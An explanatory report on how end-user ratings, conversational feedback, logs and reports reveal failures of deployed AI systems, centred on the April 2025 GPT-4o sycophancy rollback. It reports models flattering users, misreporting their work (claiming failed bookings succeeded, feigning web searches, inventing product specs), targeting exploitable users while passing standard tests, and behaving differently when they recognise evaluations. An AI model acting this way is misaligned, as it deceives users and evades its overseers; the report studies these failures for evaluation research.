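# End users as a source of evidence about how deployed AI systems fail and succeed

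## What users see that testing before release misses

End users are the people who use a finished AI product rather than build, test or sell it. They run into failures the developer never tested for, and some find good uses the developer never planned. Post-deployment evaluation, which means judging how a system behaves from its real use after release, depends heavily on what end users do, write and remember.

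ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Users of such a system are in far more varied circumstances than any test team can imitate, and they run into problems that nobody at the company was looking for. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call these problems "unknown unknowns". Their opening example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after users complained online about its sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

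### Why tests miss failures

Before release, developers run their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and ask specialists to provoke bad behaviour. Good results on these tests do not reliably carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

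Part of the gap comes from the choice of test prompts. According to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, companies mostly test with prompts that people or programs wrote for the purpose, or with real prompts that staff picked because they are difficult. Such prompts are useful for stress-testing, but they give a poor idea of how often a system fails in ordinary use. OpenAI gives that warning about its own mental-health tests in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it wrote that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

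Test prompts are also often easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether a transcript came from an evaluation or from a real user. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, against 5.38% of the real conversations, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that picks up on those cues may behave differently under test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that even a perfectly typical set of prompts would become outdated, because people adapt to a system's answers and new uses appear after release.

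Testers also aren't in the user's situation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

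In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients (a second language model playing the user) predicted these failures. The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the percentages may not hold today. On the other hand, the participants had a written scenario in front of them, while a real patient has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning.

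Tests tend to be short, too. Healthcare benchmarks contain little of the back-and-forth and messy phrasing of real use, according to *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026). This matters because long conversations can cause failures. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards for people in crisis work better in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

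OpenAI has since worked on the problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The improvement was measured in internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, so it is unclear how far it carries over to real users. The paper also describes warning signs that make sense only when two separate conversations are read together.

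Users also see what happens after a conversation ends. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had eaten sodium bromide instead of table salt, after reading in a ChatGPT exchange that bromide can replace chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. His doctors never saw the conversation log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning.

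Someone grading that answer at the time might have accepted its chemistry. The harm came from what a person did with it at home, which a test that checks only the answer cannot detect.

### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Some failures escape testing because they are rare. If a failure occurs once in every 100,000 conversations and a developer tests the system on 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5%. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure in one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version in which each query has its own probability.

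The test has about a 9.5% chance of catching the failure, so if ten developers each ran such a test, about nine of them would miss it. A 95% chance takes roughly 300,000 conversations, but Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries.

Once the developer releases the system, users hold ten million conversations a day, and the failure occurs in about 100 of them. Ten million is a modest figure, since ChatGPT would have about 170 million conversations a day even if each of its weekly users had only one a week.

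A report is an account that someone deliberately submits about a specific experience with a specific system, and the reporting rate is the share of a group that submits one. When this rate is low, the developer may be slow to hear about a failure. If a failure affects 100 users a day and one in 1,000 of them reports it, the developer gets one report every ten days on average, and about 1,000 people encounter the failure in that time. There is a 37% chance that no report arrives in a given ten-day period.

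Scale makes rare failures visible, since about a hundred people a day now run into something that the test would probably have missed. But users may not report these failures, so there could be a thousand cases in ten days without a single report.

Real reporting rates can also differ by group and by type of problem, and the rate will be close to zero for failures that users do not recognise. The man who ate bromide had no idea for three months that there was anything to report. Interpreting a set of reports therefore requires knowing the size and make-up of the reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported. Ten reports from nurses suggest a much more common problem if 100 nurses use the product than if 100,000 do.

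The same difficulty affects relative risk, the rate of harm in a group divided by the rate in the whole population. If 2% of older users come to harm and 1% of all users do, the relative risk for older users is 2. Report counts alone are not enough to calculate relative risk, because older users may be more or less likely than others to report harm.

Something rare can still affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, it would be about 1.8 million people a week. Most of those conversations may go well, but they are the ones where a rare failure would matter most.

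Researchers have found ways to get more out of testing before release. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even when a single try produces a good one, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. But someone has to name the bad behaviour in advance, so the method can't find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

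Williams and colleagues get closer to real use by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the unreleased model write the next reply. When they tested the method on past releases, they found it would have caught one new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Users would have had a hard time noticing this. For the later GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of the same behaviour per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers also acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of 1 million.

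This test uses de-identified conversations from earlier users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts and any conversation with a file attached. Even this much better test before release therefore relies partly on evidence from users, though not all users.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. After each test session, the developer updates an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The statistical guarantee holds even though the developer checks the bound repeatedly. But even a small chance of failure per conversation can produce many failures once a system is widely used. With a threshold of one in 100,000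 and ten million conversations a day, the first day of release could still include about 100 conversations with new kinds of failure.

### Five sources of evidence

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts evaluation methods by whether they come before or after release, whether they use natural or synthetic data, and whether insiders or outsiders carry them out. Evidence from users is natural data from after release. It is more useful to divide this evidence further by who starts the process and whether users know they are providing evidence.

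| Source | Who starts it | What it records | Does the user know they are giving evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | The developer offers a button or scale; the user decides to press it | A verdict, usually on one answer and often without a reason | Yes, though perhaps not what the developer will do with it |
| In-conversation feedback | The user, while trying to get something done | A correction, a repeated request, thanks | Usually not |
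| Usage log | The developer, automatically | Conversations or actions, including those that drew no complaint | Rarely at the time, even if they agreed to it in the settings |
| Public post | The user | A story or screenshot that the user chose for an audience | They know they are speaking in public, but may not think of it as evidence |
| Report | The user, through a channel that someone has set up | An account of a specific experience with a specific system | Yes |

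People who know they are giving evidence can explain what went wrong and what happened afterwards, which a conversation log cannot show, but they also choose what to tell. Logs avoid that selection and would contain all 100 daily cases in the worked example, but somebody has to know what to search for. People tend to post publicly about problems that make a good screenshot. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious flaws are not "clickworthy", especially if they affect only a small group.

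The developer can also use some of this material for training. For instance, user ratings can feed into the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase, and the ratings then change the system as well as describe it.

Other arrangements build on these sources. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users start or carry out an investigation of a system's behaviour, often by comparing posts. An incident database is a public catalogue of separate harmful events involving many AI systems, whose editors rely mostly on news reports. Aggregated individual reporting (AIR), proposed by Dai and colleagues, would collect reports about one system over time, combine them into an evaluation and tie action to the result.

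### Harm, testimony and success

A user can be the person harmed, a witness, or both. A person harmed has a claim to protection and a hearing, even if the complaint teaches the developer nothing new. Developers also need to learn what witnesses know, including when nobody was hurt. Dai and colleagues make both arguments. They say that the people who run a system cannot fully understand its behaviour without its users, and that those users deserve a serious hearing. Being harmed can also make it harder for a user to report what happened. The man with bromism was the only person known to have seen his conversation with ChatGPT, and he could tell his doctors about it only once his psychosis had begun to ease.

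Successes are evidence too, and developers can miss them for the same reasons they miss failures. A developer who collects only complaints won't learn about them. Most participants in the study by Bean and colleagues did badly, but some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. One seems to have held back a detail on purpose and used it later to check the conditions that the model had suggested. Researchers in other fields use the term "positive deviance" for unusually good results that a few people achieve with the same resources as everyone else, and for the method of finding and spreading what those people do.

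## Rating buttons and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, are the easiest user evidence to count, and a developer can train the next version directly on them. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT's thumbs data in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting update within days.

### From click to use

The developer decides where to put rating buttons and what to ask users. ChatGPT has a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and OpenAI has also shown users two slightly different answers to the same question and recorded which one they preferred. In Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold on an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with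 the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and users often give one to end a chat on a good note.

Each example in Han and colleagues' training data contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user gave the answer a heart or 0 if they didn't. A 0 can therefore come from a user who hated the answer or from one who liked it but never uses such buttons. The data doesn't include why the user did or didn't give a heart, or what they did afterwards.

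Developers can monitor ratings for sudden changes in the share that is positive. They can also compare the ratings of two versions in an A/B test, or train the model to produce answers that users are likely to rate well.

### Who bothers to rate

Suppose 10,000 people use a product and 90% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer receives 90 positive ratings and 30 negative ones. Only 75% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of users are satisfied.

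A constant gap of this kind would be harmless for monitoring, because the developer could still watch for changes. But the reporting rates can change too, as in these variations on the example:

| What happens | Satisfied users | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Satisfied users rate twice as often | 90% | 180 | 30 | 86% |
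| Dissatisfied users rate twice as often | 90% | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| The product gets worse, and the share of dissatisfied users who rate drops to 1.35% | 80% | 80 | 27 | 75% |

In the second and third rows, the product has not changed. In the last row, the number of dissatisfied users has doubled, but the dashboard shows no change because many of them have stopped pressing the button.

The share of positive ratings equals *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*), where *s* is the share of satisfied users and *k* is how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. A developer who knew *k* could calculate *s* from this share. But the developer can't get *k* from the ratings alone, and would need a separate survey that also reaches people who never press the button.

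An A/B test removes part of the problem. The developer gives two versions to two randomly chosen groups, which should contain the same mix of people who rate and people who don't, so a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. Some bias remains if the new version changes who rates. For example, a chatbot that ends its answers with a warm goodbye may collect more hearts from people who were already content, without being more helpful to anyone.

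Tests that rely on rare ratings are also noisy. Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's model on at least a million prompts each, but users leave only about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. A version lightly trained to earn hearts received 9.7% more than the baseline, or about 97 extra per million prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Meta assigned users to versions but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, and one user can leave many hearts.

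### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its GPT-4o updates on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

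OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

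The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, gives a more critical account. It reports that the new model won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to quantitative results than to the judgment of people who had used the model and disliked something about it.

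The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend users were posting screenshots of absurd praise, which spread quickly. Fortune quotes one exchange in which the chatbot congratulated a user for claiming "identity as God". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

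### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI knows what it put into the update, how its tests came out and why it released the update, and it states these as facts. It is less certain why the model changed. Its "early assessment" was that the changes, in combination, may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ratings had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither of its two accounts describes the primary signal or reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

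The accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described learning from thumbs data as something the company already did. Its longer account three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, presented the thumbs signal as an addition. Willison, in a commentary with the same title, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had collected it for years. OpenAI's two descriptions could both be true if the update added a new signal on top of older uses.

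The new signal can't explain all of the sycophancy. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI had already trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons, and that the March version it restored was still sycophantic. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

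Users' ratings probably helped cause the fault that their complaints exposed. A user who presses thumbs up judges one answer just after reading it, and a single flattering answer can be pleasant. Many of the people who complained, by contrast, had seen the model praise everything or had baited it to see how far it would go. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Fortune, guessed at the time that OpenAI had been A/B testing personalities, and compared the result to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then met a public outcry.

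OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Later models seem less sycophantic. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which also cites independent research showing improvement in later versions. These results don't show which of the promised changes helped.

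Many users wanted to keep GPT-4o anyway. When OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests led the company to restore access for paying customers, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions around the model's retirement in February 2026. Mint describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, as well as 13 lawsuits from people who say that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, breakdowns or, in at least one case, a killing. The ratings correctly showed that people liked the model, but did not measure whether it was good for them.

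### Does training on ratings cause sycophancy?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested the danger in simulation before the update. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, a second language model rated them as a user might, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. They used about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-style talk, booking a ticket, advice about a risky action and political questions.

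Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking software always failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating when told about an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to exploit. The model learned to identify them from clues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, so an average score for all users could have hidden the problem.

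Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking instead.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote their preferences into the set-up. They called the way these users rewarded risky advice unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many people do. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

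Han and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence from real users. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
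|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the most heavily trained model sometimes repeated its goodbyes over several turns. Its safety score also fell. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues showed that a small weight on a rating can push a live product towards whatever behaviour accompanies that rating, though they did not measure sycophancy directly.

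How much people reward agreement depends on whom the developer asks and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between answers, and used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user. They took the share of cases in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on models. It was 1.5 in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compared answers for a project on differing values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

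The average can hide the most important cases, such as those in which the user had made an invalid moral claim. In those cases, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. People may also prefer agreement because the user is right, but a model trained on many such choices could learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

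Other recent work suggests that sycophancy starts before models are trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. The models had reached at least 92% of their later scores before preference training began. That training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of earlier training data may be more to blame than people's preferences.

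*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why studies disagree. The paper tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been through pre-training, in which they learn to predict text, already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question. But they mostly kept their own answer when the user merely replied that it seemed wrong. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often after such an objection. That training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that preferences were the cause.

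These studies are evidence against ratings being the origin of sycophancy. They don't rule out that ratings made the April update more sycophantic, because they examined published training recipes, not a reward signal made from ChatGPT's thumbs data. A model can begin with a tendency to agree and become much more sycophantic when a developer rewards it for pleasing people. That would fit both the sycophancy of the March version and the sharp change in April.

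### Keeping ratings without rewarding flattery

There are good reasons to keep the button. OpenAI called the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts and fewer thumbs down were more likely to be active in their second week.

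Ratings can also help with decisions before release. Meta's heart-predicting model scored ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes later seen in A/B tests. The researchers recommend using the model alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures positive tone.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is difficult to measure. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's answers. Selecting models for retention may also favor sycophancy. If The Decoder's account is right, the sycophantic version won its A/B tests because people came back more often.

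Delayed ratings are meant to measure whether the advice worked. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots with simulated customers who rated them either right after the conversation or after learning something about how the purchase turned out. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, with more points for a better price. Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the end of the conversation, but their purchase scores fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way had learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on delayed ratings raised both satisfaction and purchase scores.

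In a separate study with human participants, the chatbots trained on delayed ratings again did better on both measures. However, the training used simulated customers and outcomes, and a television's resolution is easy to check. The right time to rate advice about a marriage or a medical symptom is less clear. A developer who contacts users weeks later will also hear from only some of them, so the ratings will again come from the people who choose to respond.

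Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting judgements from more representative groups and rebalancing the training data so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment makes this plausible, but the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced data to see whether it became less sycophantic. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they too left this for future work.

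A stricter option is to use ratings for diagnosis and keep them out of training. That would remove the direct reward for flattery, but some pressure would remain if the developer still used ratings to choose between versions, because releasing the best-liked candidate each time selects for likeability.

Ratings are most useful for diagnosis when staff use them to choose which conversations to read. Conversations with a thumbs down are the obvious place to start, but users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs up, so staff looking for another failure like the one in April 2025 would also need to read conversations that users liked.

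## Feedback that users give inside the conversation

Most users never press a rating button, but many react to an answer in their next message, and a developer can use that reaction to judge the answer. Unlike a thumbs down, such a message often explains what was wrong.

In the invented conversation below, a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord because her heating has broken.

| The chatbot's answer | What the tenant does next | Label | What it suggests |
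|---|---|---|---|
| An email about a lack of hot water | "It's the heating that's off, not the water" | Correction | The answer got a fact wrong, and she supplies the right one |
| An email about both problems | "Write an email saying my heating has been off since Monday" | Rephrasing | She still doesn't have what she asked for |
| A full page of legal language | "That's no good" | Complaint | Something is wrong, but she doesn't say what |
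| Three plain sentences | "Perfect, thanks. How long does he have to fix it?" | Thanks, then a new request | The email suits her |
| A claim that the legal limit is 24 hours | She closes the app | Silence | Unclear |

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) uses similar labels and adds one for requests for clarification, such as "Are you sure?" It labels only what users write, so it has no category for silence. The tenant may have left satisfied, or she may have believed a wrong answer.

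### Two public datasets

AI companies don't publish most conversations, so outside researchers have relied heavily on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), it comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to compare models, so the conversations tend to be short and include many odd or badly defined tasks. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. Its conversations are longer and closer to everyday use.

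Neither group is a good substitute for the customers of a commercial product. People testing models may be quicker to point out mistakes, and people who agreed to share their logs may keep private problems out of them.

### From a message to a label

To extract feedback, researchers first drop every conversation that ended after one answer, since a user's first message can't contain feedback on an answer. This left Don-Yehiya and colleagues with 334,319 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The discarded two-thirds probably include many conversations in which the user got a bad answer and went elsewhere.

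To classify the messages, one of the researchers read 300 conversations and set aside those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared 101 times, in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations. Users rephrased their request in 37 cases, pointed out an error in 31, asked for clarification in 24, and expressed thanks or praise in only nine.

The team then gave the same task to Mixtral, an open language model. It marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them matched the researcher's labels, a precision of 43%. Its recall (the share of real cases it found) was about 58%. Many of the mistakes were debatable, and the model never confused praise with criticism. Applied to the whole collection, the method produced 173,859 examples. If the precision stayed the same, about 99,000 of them would not count as feedback under the researchers' definition.

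Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini and had it label every follow-up message in 109 conversations. Precision was 61%, but recall was only 36%.

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In a random sample of 34 WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a later version of WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies treat questions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless the user clearly approved or disapproved. To tell whether feedback is getting worse,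 a developer should therefore keep the same definition and classifier.

Researchers then link each message to the answer the user is judging, normally the one just before the message. This can go wrong when a user returns to an earlier answer or does several things in one message. The tenant's "Perfect, thanks" is about the email, but her question about the deadline starts a new task.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use a language model to split users' feedback messages into parts and compare each part with the original request. A factual correction identifies something every good answer needed. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional preference, which the model being trained should learn to follow only where it fits. An unrelated request for a poem contains no feedback on the earlier answer.

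Filtering removes feedback that is genuine but shouldn't change the model for everyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a language model decide which pieces of genuine feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9% of them. A human reviewer judged 86.1% of a sample of these decisions correct.

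Developers also need to filter praise. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for going along with a harmful request, or encouraged it to go further. A developer who trains a model to imitate every praised answer would reward compliance with such requests.

Staff can use the resulting labels to diagnose problems, either by reading the corrections for one kind of task or by comparing the rate of complaints before and after an update. They can tolerate some wrong labels if they read the conversations before acting. Wrong labels are a bigger problem in training, because the model learns from them too.

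### How WildReward scores answers

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on users' reactions in WildChat. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, sort the reactions into five levels of satisfaction.

| Level | Example from the classifier's instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
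| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | Left out |
| Positive engagement | "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The final dataset has about 186,000 instances, each with the earlier conversation, the user's request, the answer and a score from 1 to 4. WildReward learns to predict the score without seeing the reaction. It estimates the probability that the score *y* is above each of the first three levels and calculates:

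*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer gets a reward of 2.6.

Explicit approval was so rare that Peng and colleagues looked for more positive examples among the neutral ones. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was similar in meaning. This added about 12,310 examples and made the positive set 29% larger, which implies a new positive total of roughly 55,000. They checked the idea behind this step on only 20 examples, 18 of which supported it.

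When the user's reaction is unclear, the classifier's instructions also allow it to judge the quality of the answer, so it can mark a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some of the 186,000 labels may therefore record a language model's assessment of the answer rather than a user's, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many.

Users often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. A reward model trained on these objections at face value would learn to penalise justified refusals. To prevent this, WildReward used gpt-oss-120b to check whether the model had refused and whether the request was harmful, and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset.

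With those few corrections, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal in 90.4% of cases on a test with harmful requests, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

WildReward still performed well overall. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version beat models of up to 70 billion parameters on two tests that emphasise factual accuracy, though it did worse than most on RewardBench, a broader test. When Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when trained with a conventional reward model. They also found that labels from more users produced better reward models, even with the same amount of data.

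### What a missing reaction means

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two statistical problems with learning from actions such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it. Users also react to some kinds of answers more than others, since they often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a friendly chat.

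In the model *Y* = *Y*\* × *T*, *Y*\* is 1 if the user is satisfied, *T* is 1 if the user is inclined to act, and *Y* is 1 if the developer sees the user copy the answer. A copy therefore requires both satisfaction and action. A user who doesn't copy the answer may be satisfied but not inclined to act, dissatisfied but willing to copy a better answer, or dissatisfied and someone who never copies anything.

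Suppose a chatbot gives 100 factual answers and 100 conversational ones, and users are satisfied with 80 of each. If they copy half of the satisfying factual answers and 5% of the satisfying conversational ones, the developer sees 40 copies of factual answers and four of conversational ones. A developer who measured quality by copies would conclude that the factual answers were ten times better. Among the uncopied answers, users are satisfied with 67% of the factual ones and 79% of the conversational ones, so the developer can't apply the same correction to both.

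Wang and colleagues' method estimates users' satisfaction separately from their tendency to act. For each answer that a user didn't copy, it calculates the probability of each of the three explanations and uses those probabilities in training. On a safety dataset, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in users' preferences, compared with 55% when the researchers treated every uncopied answer as a sign of dissatisfaction.

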